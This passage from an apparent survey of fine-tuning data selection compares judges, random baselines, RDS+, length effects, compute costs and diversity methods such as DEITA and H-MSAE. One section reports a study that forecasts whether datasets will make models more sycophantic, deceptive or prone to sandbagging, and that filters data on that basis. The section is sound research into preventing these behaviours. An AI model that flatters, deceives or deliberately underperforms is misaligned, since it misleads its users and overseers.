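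Using a judge from another company helps only if the two judges have different biases. Training a judge on human ratings doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that such a judge inherits the raters' biases and inconsistencies. The safest check is to have people label a random sample of both the kept and the discarded text.

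### Forecasting what a dataset will teach

A response can be accurate, detailed and relevant and still teach a model a bad habit, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict such effects before training. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets of about 1,000 examples and tested for 16 kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy, deception and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Each test had 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer. The forecaster estimated the probability that fine-tuning would make a model choose the misaligned answers significantly more often.

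Leading models did poorly when asked directly. Their scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means ranking every case with an increase above every case without one. Chen, Lee and colleagues reached 0.801 by combining four signals in a simple statistical model:

- how often this misbehaviour had increased in earlier training runs;
- how consistently the dataset pushes a model towards it, as rated by a language model with a report from an AI agent that had searched the data;
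- the highest such rating for any of the 16 misbehaviours;
- how often the model gave the misaligned answer before training.

The third signal contributed the most. Datasets that pushed a model strongly towards one kind of misbehaviour tended to cause several others as well, which fits earlier findings on emergent misalignment. This matters for data selection because the push comes from a pattern across many examples, so a judge that grades one example at a time could pass them all.

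The researchers then used the forecasts to clean 1,000 UltraChat conversations that had already passed OpenAI's content filter. A classifier read each conversation together with the forecast and removed those that showed the predicted misbehaviour. On the multiple-choice tests, the cleaned data caused the least misbehaviour in all four models they tried, with one tie against a classifier that had no forecast. But the results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of conversations at random.

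The benefit was also unclear in longer, open-ended conversations run by an automated auditing tool. GPT-4.1's score for concerning behaviour rose by 0.09 after training on the cleaned data and by 0.13 after training on the full dataset, with overlapping error bars. Training on a random half of the conversations raised it by 0.21. There is no obvious reason for a random half to be so much worse than the full dataset, so the differences between these runs may be mostly noise.

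## Does careful selection beat a random subset?

Papers on data selection often show that a model trained on high-scoring examples beats one trained on the whole pool. But a model trained on a random subset of the same size might also beat the one trained on the whole pool, so outperforming random selection is better evidence that the method works.

Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, gives a case where the two comparisons disagree. Shen picked 1,000 Alpaca examples for variety, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on them, and had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with those of other models. The results are winning scores:

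$$\text{winning score} = 1 + \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

A score of 1 means an even match. The varied subset scored 1.02 against the full pool but only 0.89 against a random subset of 1,000. The first comparison alone would have made the method look like a small success.

The full pool was a weak baseline here. On seven benchmarks, the model averaged 47.4 before fine-tuning, 46.2 after training on all of Alpaca, and 47.9 after training on a random subset. Even an uninformative selection score would therefore have looked good compared with the full pool. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* found instead that random subsets of Alpaca always did worse than the full set, but it compared them with the official Alpaca model, so the training settings may also have differed.

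### Six methods on two large pools

Most early methods selected at most 10,000 examples from pools of 50,000 to 200,000, while developers of real assistants often work with millions. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested six methods on two larger pools. They used OpenHermes 2.5, which has about a million mostly model-written examples from 16 sources, and the roughly 440,000 English conversations among WildChat's one million.

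None of the six methods needs a stronger outside model as a judge. Two of them are LESS and IFD. Of the other four, SelectIT has the model rate the examples itself, cross-entropy favours text the model predicts badly, DiverseEvol adds the examples least like those already chosen, and ZIP looks for sets with little repetition by checking how well they compress. Each method chose 10,000 examples. The table shows averages over five benchmarks, one of them scored in two ways.

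| Training data | OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | OpenHermes, Llama-3-8B | WildChat, Qwen2-7B | WildChat, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |
| Random, range of five runs | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
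| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |

A method no better than chance would beat all five random runs one time in six, or about 4 times in these 24 results. The methods did so 5 times and fell below all five runs 10 times. ZIP has the best record. It beat every random run on WildChat with both models but did not do so on OpenHermes.

Xia, Yu and colleagues also report that no method was significantly better than random selection. Their test is weak evidence for this, because it pools scores from benchmarks on which the models get from about 30% to over 80%, and a gain of one or two points would be too small to detect amid that variation. LESS was also at a disadvantage, because it normally needs examples of the target task but here got 1,000 random examples from the pool.

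The full pool beat all 20 random runs, and only ZIP matched it, in one of the four settings. So on these pools no subset beat the full pool, at least when every model trained for three epochs. The full-pool models received 40 to 100 times as many updates as the others, which complicates this comparison as well as the comparisons between budgets in *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026).

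### Why RDS+ improved as the pool grew

Ivison and colleagues went further, selecting up to 2.5 million examples from a pool of 5.8 million. They built the pool from the datasets behind Tülu 2, an openly released assistant, but didn't downsample them as its developers had. About 94% of the pool came from two collections, OpenOrca and FLAN, so they tried two kinds of random selection, one from the whole pool and one that drew equally from each dataset.

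The first two columns of results below are averages over seven tasks, with a separate subset and model for each task. The last column is for a single model used for all seven.

| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced by dataset | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
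| Middling perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | not run |
| NV-Embed similarity | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| GTR similarity | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

IFD and the two perplexity rules did worse than both kinds of random selection in every column, and their scores fell when the pool was larger. A plain random sample should be equally good whichever pool it comes from, and its average moved by only 0.2 points, so the falls of 3 or 4 points for IFD and high perplexity are probably real. Selecting 10,000 examples takes the top 5% of a pool of 200,000 but only the top 0.17% of a pool of 5.8 million, and text with such extreme scores may well be odd or garbled.

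RDS+ looks for examples similar to those in the target tasks, so a larger pool gives it closer matches. This can't be the whole explanation, because NV-Embed, a separate model that turns text into vectors, used the same targets and selection procedure but lost to balanced random selection on the largest subset. The choice of representation evidently matters, but a model's rank on general embedding tests was a poor guide to how well it selected data, since NV-Embed ranked first on a leading test at the time.

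With 326,000 examples, RDS+ scored within 0.1 points of training on the full pool and 3.4 points above balanced random selection. More than half of that lead came from one of the seven tasks, school mathematics. Balancing the datasets raised random selection's score by 3 points with no extra compute.

The lead also depended on knowing the tasks in advance. When Ivison and colleagues used WildChat conversations as targets instead, the lead over balanced random selection shrank to 0.3 points. Targets from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat requests, worked well on this pool (50.4) but badly on the 4.8 million examples behind Tülu 3. On that larger pool, the Arena Hard subset scored 67.3, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection and 76.1 for RDS+ with targets from the test tasks. These results are good evidence for selection when a developer knows the tasks, but much weaker evidence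 for it when the data is for a general assistant.

### Results that change with the budget

A method's ranking can change with the size of the subset. *Chasing Random* covers more than 60 combinations of dataset, method and subset size, with subsets of up to 10,000 examples. On Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 examples written by Databricks employees, IFD was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. Only DEITA, which combines learned scores with a check against near-duplicates, consistently beat random selection in the chat comparisons. The scores still carried some information, since models trained on random samples of the examples that no method had chosen usually did worse than all the others.

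For selection aimed at a known task, Nayak and colleagues found that the best methods led clearly with 500 or 1,000 examples and that the lead generally shrank by 10,000. They also proved an upper limit on how much better the best-matching subset of B examples can do than a random one. The main term that depends on B is proportional to

$$B^{-1/d}$$

where d is the number of dimensions in the representation. Their gradient representations have 8,192, so raising B from 500 to 10,000 would reduce this term by only 0.04%. The theorem can explain the shrinking lead only if the data really vary along far fewer dimensions, which Nayak and colleagues consider possible. A simpler explanation is that the closest matches run out, and each further pick resembles the target less.

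RDS+ also did less well in their tests. With larger budgets, its subsets sometimes gave a higher loss on the target examples than random subsets did. LESS was best on three of the five tasks, but RDS+ matched or beat it with another pool.

Random selection was still hard to beat in late 2026. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compares it with five difficulty scores and finds it consistently competitive and often the best. Accuracy levelled off by the time models had half the data. In one of four settings in *Overcoming Prior Barriers* (2026), random selection averaged 65.6, beating every existing method but not the paper's new one. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) reports a clear gain over random selection when the pool and the target data came from different places, but only a small gain when both came from the same dataset. That makes sense because a random sample of such a pool already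 resembles the target.

### Compressed representations

*On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (Shu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that a small subset can beat a very large pool. The researchers noticed that RDS-style vectors contain a lot of repetition. When they kept only the sign of each number in the pool's vectors, the selected data trained an equally good model (87.7% on school mathematics, against 87.6%).

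Their better method, CRDS-W, therefore whitens the vectors before comparing them. If e is an example's vector and ē the average over the pool, the new vector is

$$\tilde{e} = (e - \bar{e})\,W$$

The matrix W keeps the 512 or 1,024 directions in which the vectors vary most and rescales the vectors to vary equally along each. Without this step, a few directions that most examples share can dominate the cosine similarity.

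Shu and colleagues applied it to the 2 million fine-tuning examples for Ling-mini-2.0, a 16-billion-parameter model. The scores are averages over four benchmarks and five runs.

| Method | 70,000 examples (3.5%) | 100,000 examples (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.58 | 82.55 |
| Middling perplexity | 81.87 | 82.49 |
| Longest responses | 74.24 | 74.53 |
| RDS+ | 82.60 | 82.28 |
| CRDS-W | 83.96 | 83.86 |
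| Full pool (100%) | 83.25 | 83.25 |

CRDS-W beat the full pool by 0.71 and 0.61 points. Its lead over random selection was larger, about 1.3 points, because the random subsets did worse than the full pool. This advantage is small and may not hold up, and two choices probably inflate it. Shu and colleagues describe retrieving the pool examples most similar to the test questions themselves, while Ivison and colleagues kept their target examples separate from the test. Shu and colleagues also tried two sizes for the whitened vectors and reported the better one.

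RDS+ had the same access to the targets here, but it did no better than random selection. This is probably because a random sample reflects the mixture of its pool. Ling's developers had already curated its data, which was balanced across many kinds of task, while the Tülu 2 pool was unbalanced.

### The in-context-learning criterion

The other favourable result from 2026 comes from *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, which scores an example by putting it in the prompt and measuring how much easier it makes related examples for the model. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were each trained on the highest-scoring 10% of two model-written datasets, Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, their winning scores against models trained on the full pool were between 1.17 and 1.31.

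These four comparisons had no random baseline. The study's four rival methods, including IFD and DEITA, also beat the full pool every time, so perhaps almost any 10% would have. On WizardLM with Llama, IFD did slightly better than the new method. The chat results also weaken when the scoring corrects for length. On the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval, the selected subset lost to the full pool in two of the four settings. (The paper gives exactly the same full-pool figures for both models on Alpaca-GPT4, so one pair may be a copying error.)

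One experiment on medical data did include a random baseline, and careful selection easily beat it. The models were trained on 30% of a set of medical questions and answers, then tested on three multiple-choice exams.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Mistral-7B, average |
|---|---|---|
| Random 30% | 35.8% | 35.4% |
| Selected 30% | 50.3% | 42.2% |
| Full pool | 52.0% | 40.8% |

A lead of 14.5 points over random selection far exceeds any in the larger studies. It is also hard to believe that a random 30% of the data could lower Llama's accuracy on one exam from 71% to 46%. The paper gives only one random result per model, and a run that failed to learn the answer format could cause such a drop.

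### Length as a rival explanation

Choosing the longest responses takes almost no computation, and Shen found that it worked better than selecting by quality or diversity scores. A model trained on Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses had a winning score of 1.45 against the full pool and 1.46 against a random 1,000. Models trained on the shortest responses lost nearly every comparison.

GPT-4 was the judge, and its bias toward long answers could explain the wins. Shen checked 50 of them by hand and found only 4 in which GPT-4 had preferred a worse answer because it was more detailed. In 33 others, both answers did what the prompt asked and the longer one was more helpful. Telling GPT-4 to ignore length changed only about 6% of its verdicts, though a biased judge might fail to follow that instruction.

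Tests without a judge give better support for selecting by length. On the seven benchmarks mentioned earlier, the model trained on long responses averaged 49.9, two points above random selection. Xia, Yu and colleagues grouped their pools by topic and took long examples from each group. With Llama-3-8B, this beat the average random run by 3.2 points on OpenHermes and 2.2 on WildChat, where it also beat the full pool. With Qwen2-7B, it did no better than random on one pool and slightly worse on the other. They suggest that weaker base models gain the most from long texts.

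But choosing the longest responses can also fail badly. In Shu and colleagues' experiments, it did about 8 points worse than random selection, mostly because scores collapsed on a set of hard reasoning tasks. In *Chasing Random*, which corrects its chat comparisons for length, it did not reliably beat random selection. Selecting by length also favours certain tasks. About 70% of the instructions in Shen's Alpaca subset were requests to write, generate, create or compose something.

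Many elaborate selection scores may partly measure length. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, the responses chosen by IFD average 317 tokens and those chosen by SelectIT average 115. At those averages, 10,000 examples chosen by IFD would contain almost three times as many response tokens as 10,000 chosen by SelectIT. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) suggests that long texts might be useful because they activate more distinct features inside a model. In Alpaca, it finds a correlation of 0.92 between a text's length and the number of distinct features it activates.

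Selection methods for reasoning data disagree about length. *Select2Reason* (2025) recommends choosing the longest chains of reasoning, a rule that takes little compute. Scores that favor text the model assigns high probability tend to select shorter responses. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026), the responses they selected averaged 9,800 tokens, while those they rejected averaged 15,400. The cause was the length of the individual steps rather than total length, since longer responses scored slightly better.

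Length doesn't explain everything about how a selected subset performs. *ProDS* (2025) reports a test that rebuilt a selected 5% of Alpaca with the longest possible responses while keeping the same spread of topics, and the trained model hardly changed. A fair way to check whether a given score is just selecting for length is to compare its subset with a random one of matching lengths. *MADS* (2026) does this for instructions, drawing random examples with the same distribution of instruction lengths as its selected set. Few other studies do, and for a judge that scores long answers higher, matching response lengths would matter more.

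### When scoring costs more than training

The developer has to score the whole pool before selecting from it, which takes some of the computation that selection is supposed to save. Suppose the pool has 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each and the model has 7 billion parameters. Training on a token takes three times as much computation as reading it, by the previous section's rule of thumb. The table shows the computation needed to train on 5% of the pool for two epochs, in units of 10¹⁸ operations.

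| Approach | Scoring | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RDS+, 5% | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Whole pool | 0 | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| LESS, 5% | 6.72 | 0.21 | 6.93 |

LESS takes 65% more compute than training on everything, because it requires preliminary training and three gradient passes over the whole pool. Updating only the added weights might save a third of the compute on each pass, but LESS would still take more compute than the full run.

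RDS+ is much cheaper, but a random subset of the same size is no longer its fairest opponent. For the price of reading P examples, a developer could train for two epochs on P/6 additional random ones. In the 5.8-million pool, that is about 970,000 examples. Ivison and colleagues accordingly found that RDS+ was worth its cost only for subsets of roughly 326,000 or more. (The formula in their appendix seems to charge RDS+ for reading the pool twice, so the true threshold may be lower.)

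*Chasing Random* reports that, on rented hardware, fine-tuning on all of Alpaca cost $15.60, while scoring it cost $33.80 with DEITA and $111 with IFD. Grading it with ChatGPT, as AlpaGasus does, cost $12.66, which leaves almost no saving after training on the chosen examples. The high cost of IFD probably reflects slow software more than the method, because scoring should need less computation than an epoch of training but took about 20 times as long. Xia, Yu and colleagues needed five to seven days on eight GPUs for another method, DiverseEvol, and gave up on one that would have taken more than 2,000 hours on 40 GPUs.

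Selection is easier to justify when a small model chooses data for a large one. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, estimate that the trained model must be about 5 times the size of the selecting model for perplexity to justify the compute it uses, and 10 times for gradients. Nayak and colleagues found that even a model with 135 million parameters could choose useful data with LESS. Developers can also reuse the scores, which spreads the compute over several training runs. Otherwise, the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) concludes, simple rules or random sampling make better use of a limited budget.

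### Pools of purely user-written text

Almost none of this evidence comes from answers that ordinary users wrote. In the pool of 5.8 million examples, only OpenAssistant and LIMA contain a substantial share of such answers, and together they make up 0.15% of the pool. ChatGPT generated WildChat's replies, and models generated most or all of OpenHermes, WizardLM and both versions of Alpaca.

Dolly is the closest substitute, although its writers were employees. Shen's winning scores on it are worse for quality scoring than those on Alpaca:

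| Selected by | Examples | Against the full pool | Against random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's quality grade | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| ChatGPT's quality grade | 3,000 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| Longest response | 1,000 | 1.14 | 1.28 |
| Longest response | 3,000 | 1.15 | 1.25 |

With 1,000 examples, the quality grade lost clearly to the full pool and did no better than chance. With 3,000 it beat both.

Selection should help more with raw forum text than with one chatbot's replies, which are fairly even in quality. A forum thread may contain an expert answer, a joke and an advert, and a random sample keeps all three in their original proportions. In LIMA, even simple filters helped on Stack Exchange data. But researchers developed most model-based scores on chatbot text, so these scores may work less well on human answers.

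Anyone testing a score on a forum pool should therefore draw the random baseline after removing duplicates, spam and very short replies. Otherwise the measured benefit of a compute-heavy score will include gains that a few simple rules could have produced.

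## Diversity: definition, measurement and the trade against quality

A random subset keeps roughly the same mix of topics and styles as its pool. A subset of the highest-scoring examples may lose a whole topic if the scorer rates that topic lower than the rest. Many selection methods are therefore also designed to keep the subset diverse, though definitions of diversity vary.

### Four kinds of diversity

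A fine-tuning set can be diverse in its prompts, its responses and its writers. A fourth kind of diversity is how much the trained model's answers differ when people ask it the same thing many times. A set can be high in one kind and low in another. The next section covers dialects and social groups, which are a separate matter.

| Set | Prompts | Responses | Writers of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
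| LIMA's 1,000 examples | Many subjects | Many subjects, one style | Many people |
| Fifty stories for one writing prompt | One | Very different | Fifty people |
| A log of one chatbot's conversations | Many subjects | Many subjects, one style | One model |
| One expert's answers on a single forum | One subject | One subject, one style | One person |

*Mind the Gap* (2025) uses data of the kind described in the second row, r/WritingPrompts prompts with at least 50 human stories each, to compare the variety in a model's stories with the variety in people's. *LIMA* deliberately combines varied prompts with a uniform style, and it credits varied prompts for the better results from training on Stack Exchange than on wikiHow.

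Human writers usually add variety that models don't. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports a semantic diversity of 0.971 for human-written data and 0.951 for model-written data, with different models scoring about the same. Vocabulary also grew much faster in the human data as the amount of text increased. But the number of writers is only a rough guide to diversity, because a hundred forum users who paste in answers from the same chatbot add little variety.

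### Three measures and a small example

The simplest measure of diversity is coverage, the number of clusters or tags a set includes. #InsTag, for instance, has a language model tag every prompt by topic and intention, and adds an example only if it has a tag the subset lacks.

Another measure is the distance from each example to its nearest neighbour, usually between embeddings. DiverseEvol, one of the methods that Xia, Yu and colleagues tested, selects by this distance. It adds the example whose nearest neighbour in the subset S is furthest away:

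$$\arg\max_{i \notin S}\ \min_{j \in S}\ \Delta(x_i, x_j)$$

Effective rank measures how many independent directions the embeddings spread over. The embeddings form the rows of a matrix, whose singular values σ_k show how far the set extends along each direction. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares p_k, and the effective rank is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{eRank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

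Suppose a set has four examples. Those on the same topic have identical embeddings of length 1, and those on different topics have embeddings at right angles, so the cosine distance between two examples is either 0 or 1.

| Examples per topic | Topics covered | Average distance to nearest neighbour | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3, 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.93 |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |
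| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | 4.00 |

In the second row, the singular values are √3 and 1, so the shares are 0.634 and 0.366, the entropy is 0.657 and its exponential, the effective rank, is 1.93. The measures rank the two middle rows differently. Coverage is the same for both, nearest-neighbour distance is higher for the uneven set because one of its items has no close neighbour, and effective rank is slightly higher for the even set.

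The result also depends on what the developer embeds. Embedding only the prompts measures the diversity of prompts, while embedding whole conversations mixes prompts and responses. None of the measures distinguishes variety from noise. A post full of garbled characters is far from everything else, so a rule that selects only by distance will pick it early. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) warns that optimising for diversity or quality alone may favour shorter responses.

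### Ranking by score and skipping near-copies

The best-known early method for combining scores with diversity is DEITA, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* It works as follows:

1. ChatGPT rewrites each of 2,000 Alpaca instructions five times, making it more complex each time. It then scores all six versions side by side, which brings out small differences that it misses when it scores examples separately. It does the same for the quality of the responses.
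2. Two 7-billion-parameter models learn to predict these scores and apply them to the whole pool.
3. The method multiplies each example's complexity and quality scores and sorts the pool by the product.
4. It goes down the list and keeps an example only if its similarity to the nearest example already kept is below 0.9. It stops when the subset is full.

(The paper calls the quantity in step 4 a distance, but the rule makes sense only if it is a similarity.)

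Liu and colleagues selected 6,000 examples from a pool of 300,000 model-written and chat examples and fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on them. The model scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.84 when trained on 6,000 random examples. Selecting by quality alone gave 6.19, and selecting by complexity alone gave 6.27. Training on about 3,000 selected examples matched training on the full pool, and scores rose and then fell as the subset grew further.

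Their separate test of diversity is weaker evidence. On a smaller and noisier pool, the similarity filter scored 4.68 and random selection 4.34. But the filter, as they describe it, goes through a pool already sorted by quality and complexity, so the gain may not come from diversity. In their other comparisons, random selection from the same pool scored 4.93, higher than the filter's 4.68.

### A dozen candidates in three topics

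Suppose a developer wants to choose six of twelve forum answers about coding, cooking and travel. An asterisk marks a near-copy of the best answer on its topic.

| Topic | Scores | Top six | Skip near-copies | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 9.6, 9.4\*, 9.2\*, 8.8 | 9.6, 9.4, 9.2, 8.8 | 9.6, 8.8 | 9.6, 9.4 |
| Cooking | 9.0, 8.4\*, 8.1, 6.4 | 9.0, 8.4 | 9.0, 8.1 | 9.0, 8.4 |
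| Travel | 7.8, 7.2, 6.0, 4.0 | none | 7.8, 7.2 | 7.8, 7.2 |
| Average score of subset | | 9.07 | 8.42 | 8.57 |

The top six answers include none about travel. DEITA's rule skips the three near-copies, so its selection extends far enough down the list to include travel answers.

The last column uses a coverage objective with diminishing returns. The value of a subset is the square root of the total score in each topic, added up over the topics:

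$$F(S) = \sum_{\text{topics}} \sqrt{\text{total score of the chosen answers on that topic}}$$

At each step, the developer adds the answer that raises F the most. The first is the best coding answer, which adds √9.6, or 3.10. The second-best coding answer would then add only √19.0 − √9.6, or 1.26, so the developer next adds the best cooking answer (3.00) and the best travel answer (2.79). The developer then uses the same calculation to add a second answer on each topic.

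The two rules solve different problems. If there were no near-copies, DEITA's rule would choose the same six answers as ranking by score, and travel would still be missing. The coverage objective always rewards adding a neglected topic, but with topics this broad it doesn't account for the 9.4 coding answer nearly repeating the 9.6 one. Narrower topics would help.

Both rules lower the average score, but this is a real loss only if the travel answers are worse. The scorer may instead give lower scores to the way people write about travel. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026) warns that filtering can favour some styles, for instance by undervaluing short answers that are correct and useful.

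*Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* takes a simpler approach and gives each cluster a quota in proportion to its size. However, with 500 or 2,000 clusters instead of 1,000, the method did only about as well as random selection.

### H-MSAE

*H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent coverage method. The method converts each conversation into an embedding and passes it through a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes it with a few active features out of 16,384. The features range from broad to narrow, so a post about sourdough might activate one for food and another for fermentation. An example that activates a narrow feature also counts towards the broader ones above it.

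Leaving out the weights for the different levels, the objective is

$$F(S) = \sum_f \phi\Big(\sum_{i \in S} \omega_i\, z_{if}\Big), \qquad \phi(t) \approx t^{0.85}$$

Here z_{if} is how strongly example i activates feature f, and ω_i is a weight that rises with the example's quality, as rated by DEITA's scorer. Doubling the coverage of a feature raises its value by 80%, so the returns diminish slowly. The scorer tends to give short examples higher scores, so the method also sets a quota for each of 40 length bands.

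Cui and colleagues selected 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in the Tülu 3 fine-tuning set. The table lists their measurements of the subsets alongside their overall scores for Qwen3-4B. MIG is an earlier coverage method that uses tags.

| Subset | Average quality | Effective rank | Overall score, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.848 | 156.07 | 55.54 |
| #InsTag | 4.049 | 154.10 | 57.06 |
| DEITA | 3.776 | 150.12 | 55.18 |
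| MIG | 4.598 | 149.13 | 57.39 |
| H-MSAE | 4.993 | 158.15 | 58.18 |

H-MSAE has the highest quality and the highest effective rank, so quality and diversity don't have to conflict. But the order of the overall scores matches the order of quality exactly and has little relation to effective rank. The random subset has the second-highest effective rank and the second-worst score, while MIG has the lowest effective rank and the second-best score. The effective ranks are all within about 6% of each other, so these subsets may not differ enough in diversity to show the effect of diversity on the scores. DEITA's subset scored below random on DEITA's own quality scorer, probably because the method also rewards complexity.

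The overall score averages two parts: six benchmarks with checkable answers, and three sets of chat prompts graded by a judge model.

| Base model | Benchmarks: full pool | Random | H-MSAE | Chat: full pool | Random | H-MSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.02 | 61.52 | 63.19 | 26.33 | 25.13 | 29.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.97 | 76.35 | 77.35 | 36.32 | 34.73 | 39.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.03 | 75.75 | 80.26 | 33.00 | 38.91 | 42.96 |
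| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.43 | 64.56 | 63.03 | 36.74 | 36.06 | 40.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.65 | 61.14 | 60.66 | 39.17 | 37.12 | 41.89 |

H-MSAE beat random selection on chat by 4 to 5 points with every model. On the benchmarks, it roughly matched the full pool with the Qwen models but scored 7 points below it with Llama, where even random selection did better. The Mistral comparison is unreliable because the full-pool model got only 35% on a set of science questions where every subset model got at least 72%. That low score looks more like a formatting failure than a lack of knowledge. With a normal score on that test, the full pool would have won overall.

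Cui and colleagues separated the effects of coverage and quality by comparing H-MSAE with random selection and selection by quality alone, using the same length quotas for all three. They trained Qwen3-4B three times on each subset. The average scores were 56.64 for random selection, 58.14 for quality alone and 58.86 for H-MSAE, so about two thirds of H-MSAE's lead over random selection came from quality and one third from coverage. The 0.72-point gain from coverage is plausible but uncertain, since the quality-only runs had a standard deviation of 0.43.

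### Whether quality or diversity matters more

Cui and colleagues also offer a theory. For one small training step on a subset of B examples, they derive the expected improvement on the target task:

$$\mathbb{E}[U(S)] \approx C_B + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\left[\frac{\nu\,Q(S)}{B} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{B}\Big)\,\chi\,D(S)\right]$$

Q is the average quality. D is one minus the average cosine similarity between the directions in which the examples update the model. η is the step size, ν is the amount of noise in a single example's update, χ measures the curvature of the loss, and C_B doesn't depend on which examples are in the subset.

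The paper's point is that the quality and diversity terms are both positive. But the quality term shrinks in proportion to 1/B and the diversity term doesn't, so with 50,000 examples, quality should hardly matter unless the noise is very large. Yet in the paper's own experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, removing the quality weights lowered the overall score from 46.79 to 45.35. This is probably because the theory treats a bad example as a good one with random noise added, whereas real bad answers often share the same mistakes.

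Xia, Yu and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quality when a pool has many sources. On OpenHermes, which has 16 sources, both diversity methods beat all four quality methods with both base models. On WildChat, where all the replies come from one family of chatbots, neither kind of method consistently did better. However, their "quality" methods included LESS, IFD and cross-entropy, which measure influence or difficulty rather than whether an answer is good.

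*ZGCM-1* (2026) reports a result that favors quality over diversity. It compares two versions of the same base model, one fine-tuned on 1.833 million examples filtered to keep a broad range of abilities and the other on 1.145 million that passed the strictest checks of quality and style. The stricter set gave the higher average over six benchmarks, 68.83 against 67.98. It scored 3.5 points higher on a set of hard reasoning tasks but 2.2 points lower on mathematics. A set of more than a million examples can lose a third of its data and still cover most tasks, so this result is weak evidence about subsets of a few thousand.

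### Narrow data and repetitive models

A model trained on a narrow subset might also give narrower answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical:

$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

If people split 50%, 30% and 20% between three answers, C is 0.38 and the effective number of answers, 1/C, is about 2.6. Dividing the model's C by the population's gives a ratio of 1 when the two are equally diverse, and 2 when the model has half as many effective answers as the population.

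In one experiment, four small instruction-tuned models were fine-tuned on people's answers to three opinion surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of 1 on every survey. In a second experiment, on programs that people had written, two models started out more varied than the human programmers and two started out less varied. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

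A bound explains why this should happen:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The right-hand side measures how badly the model q predicts the data distribution p, so a model that imitates its data closely enough must also match the data's diversity. But if a filter keeps only the most popular of the three answers above, p itself changes and C becomes 1, so the model's output becomes less varied as it learns the filtered data better.

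Small sets are also risky because a model's ratio can move away from 1 early in fine-tuning. Qwen3.5-2B started close to 1, but its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before coming back down. The survey answers were multiple-choice, and free text may need far more than 3,000 examples.

In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, which has one model-written response per instruction. They measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt overlapped in words and phrases, on a scale from 0 to 100. In 11 of 12 comparisons, fine-tuning made the answers more alike. For OLMo-2-13B, overlap rose from 12.3 to 24.5 for stories and from 13.9 to 45.0 for answers to short instructions. Quality also rose, from 3.7 to 4.8 out of 5 for the stories.

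They then changed the training loss to give more weight to words to which the model had assigned low probability and to keep it from becoming overconfident. With the same data, the overlap was 11.9 for stories and 21.3 for short instructions, and story quality was still 4.6. Much of the narrowing therefore came from the training loss.

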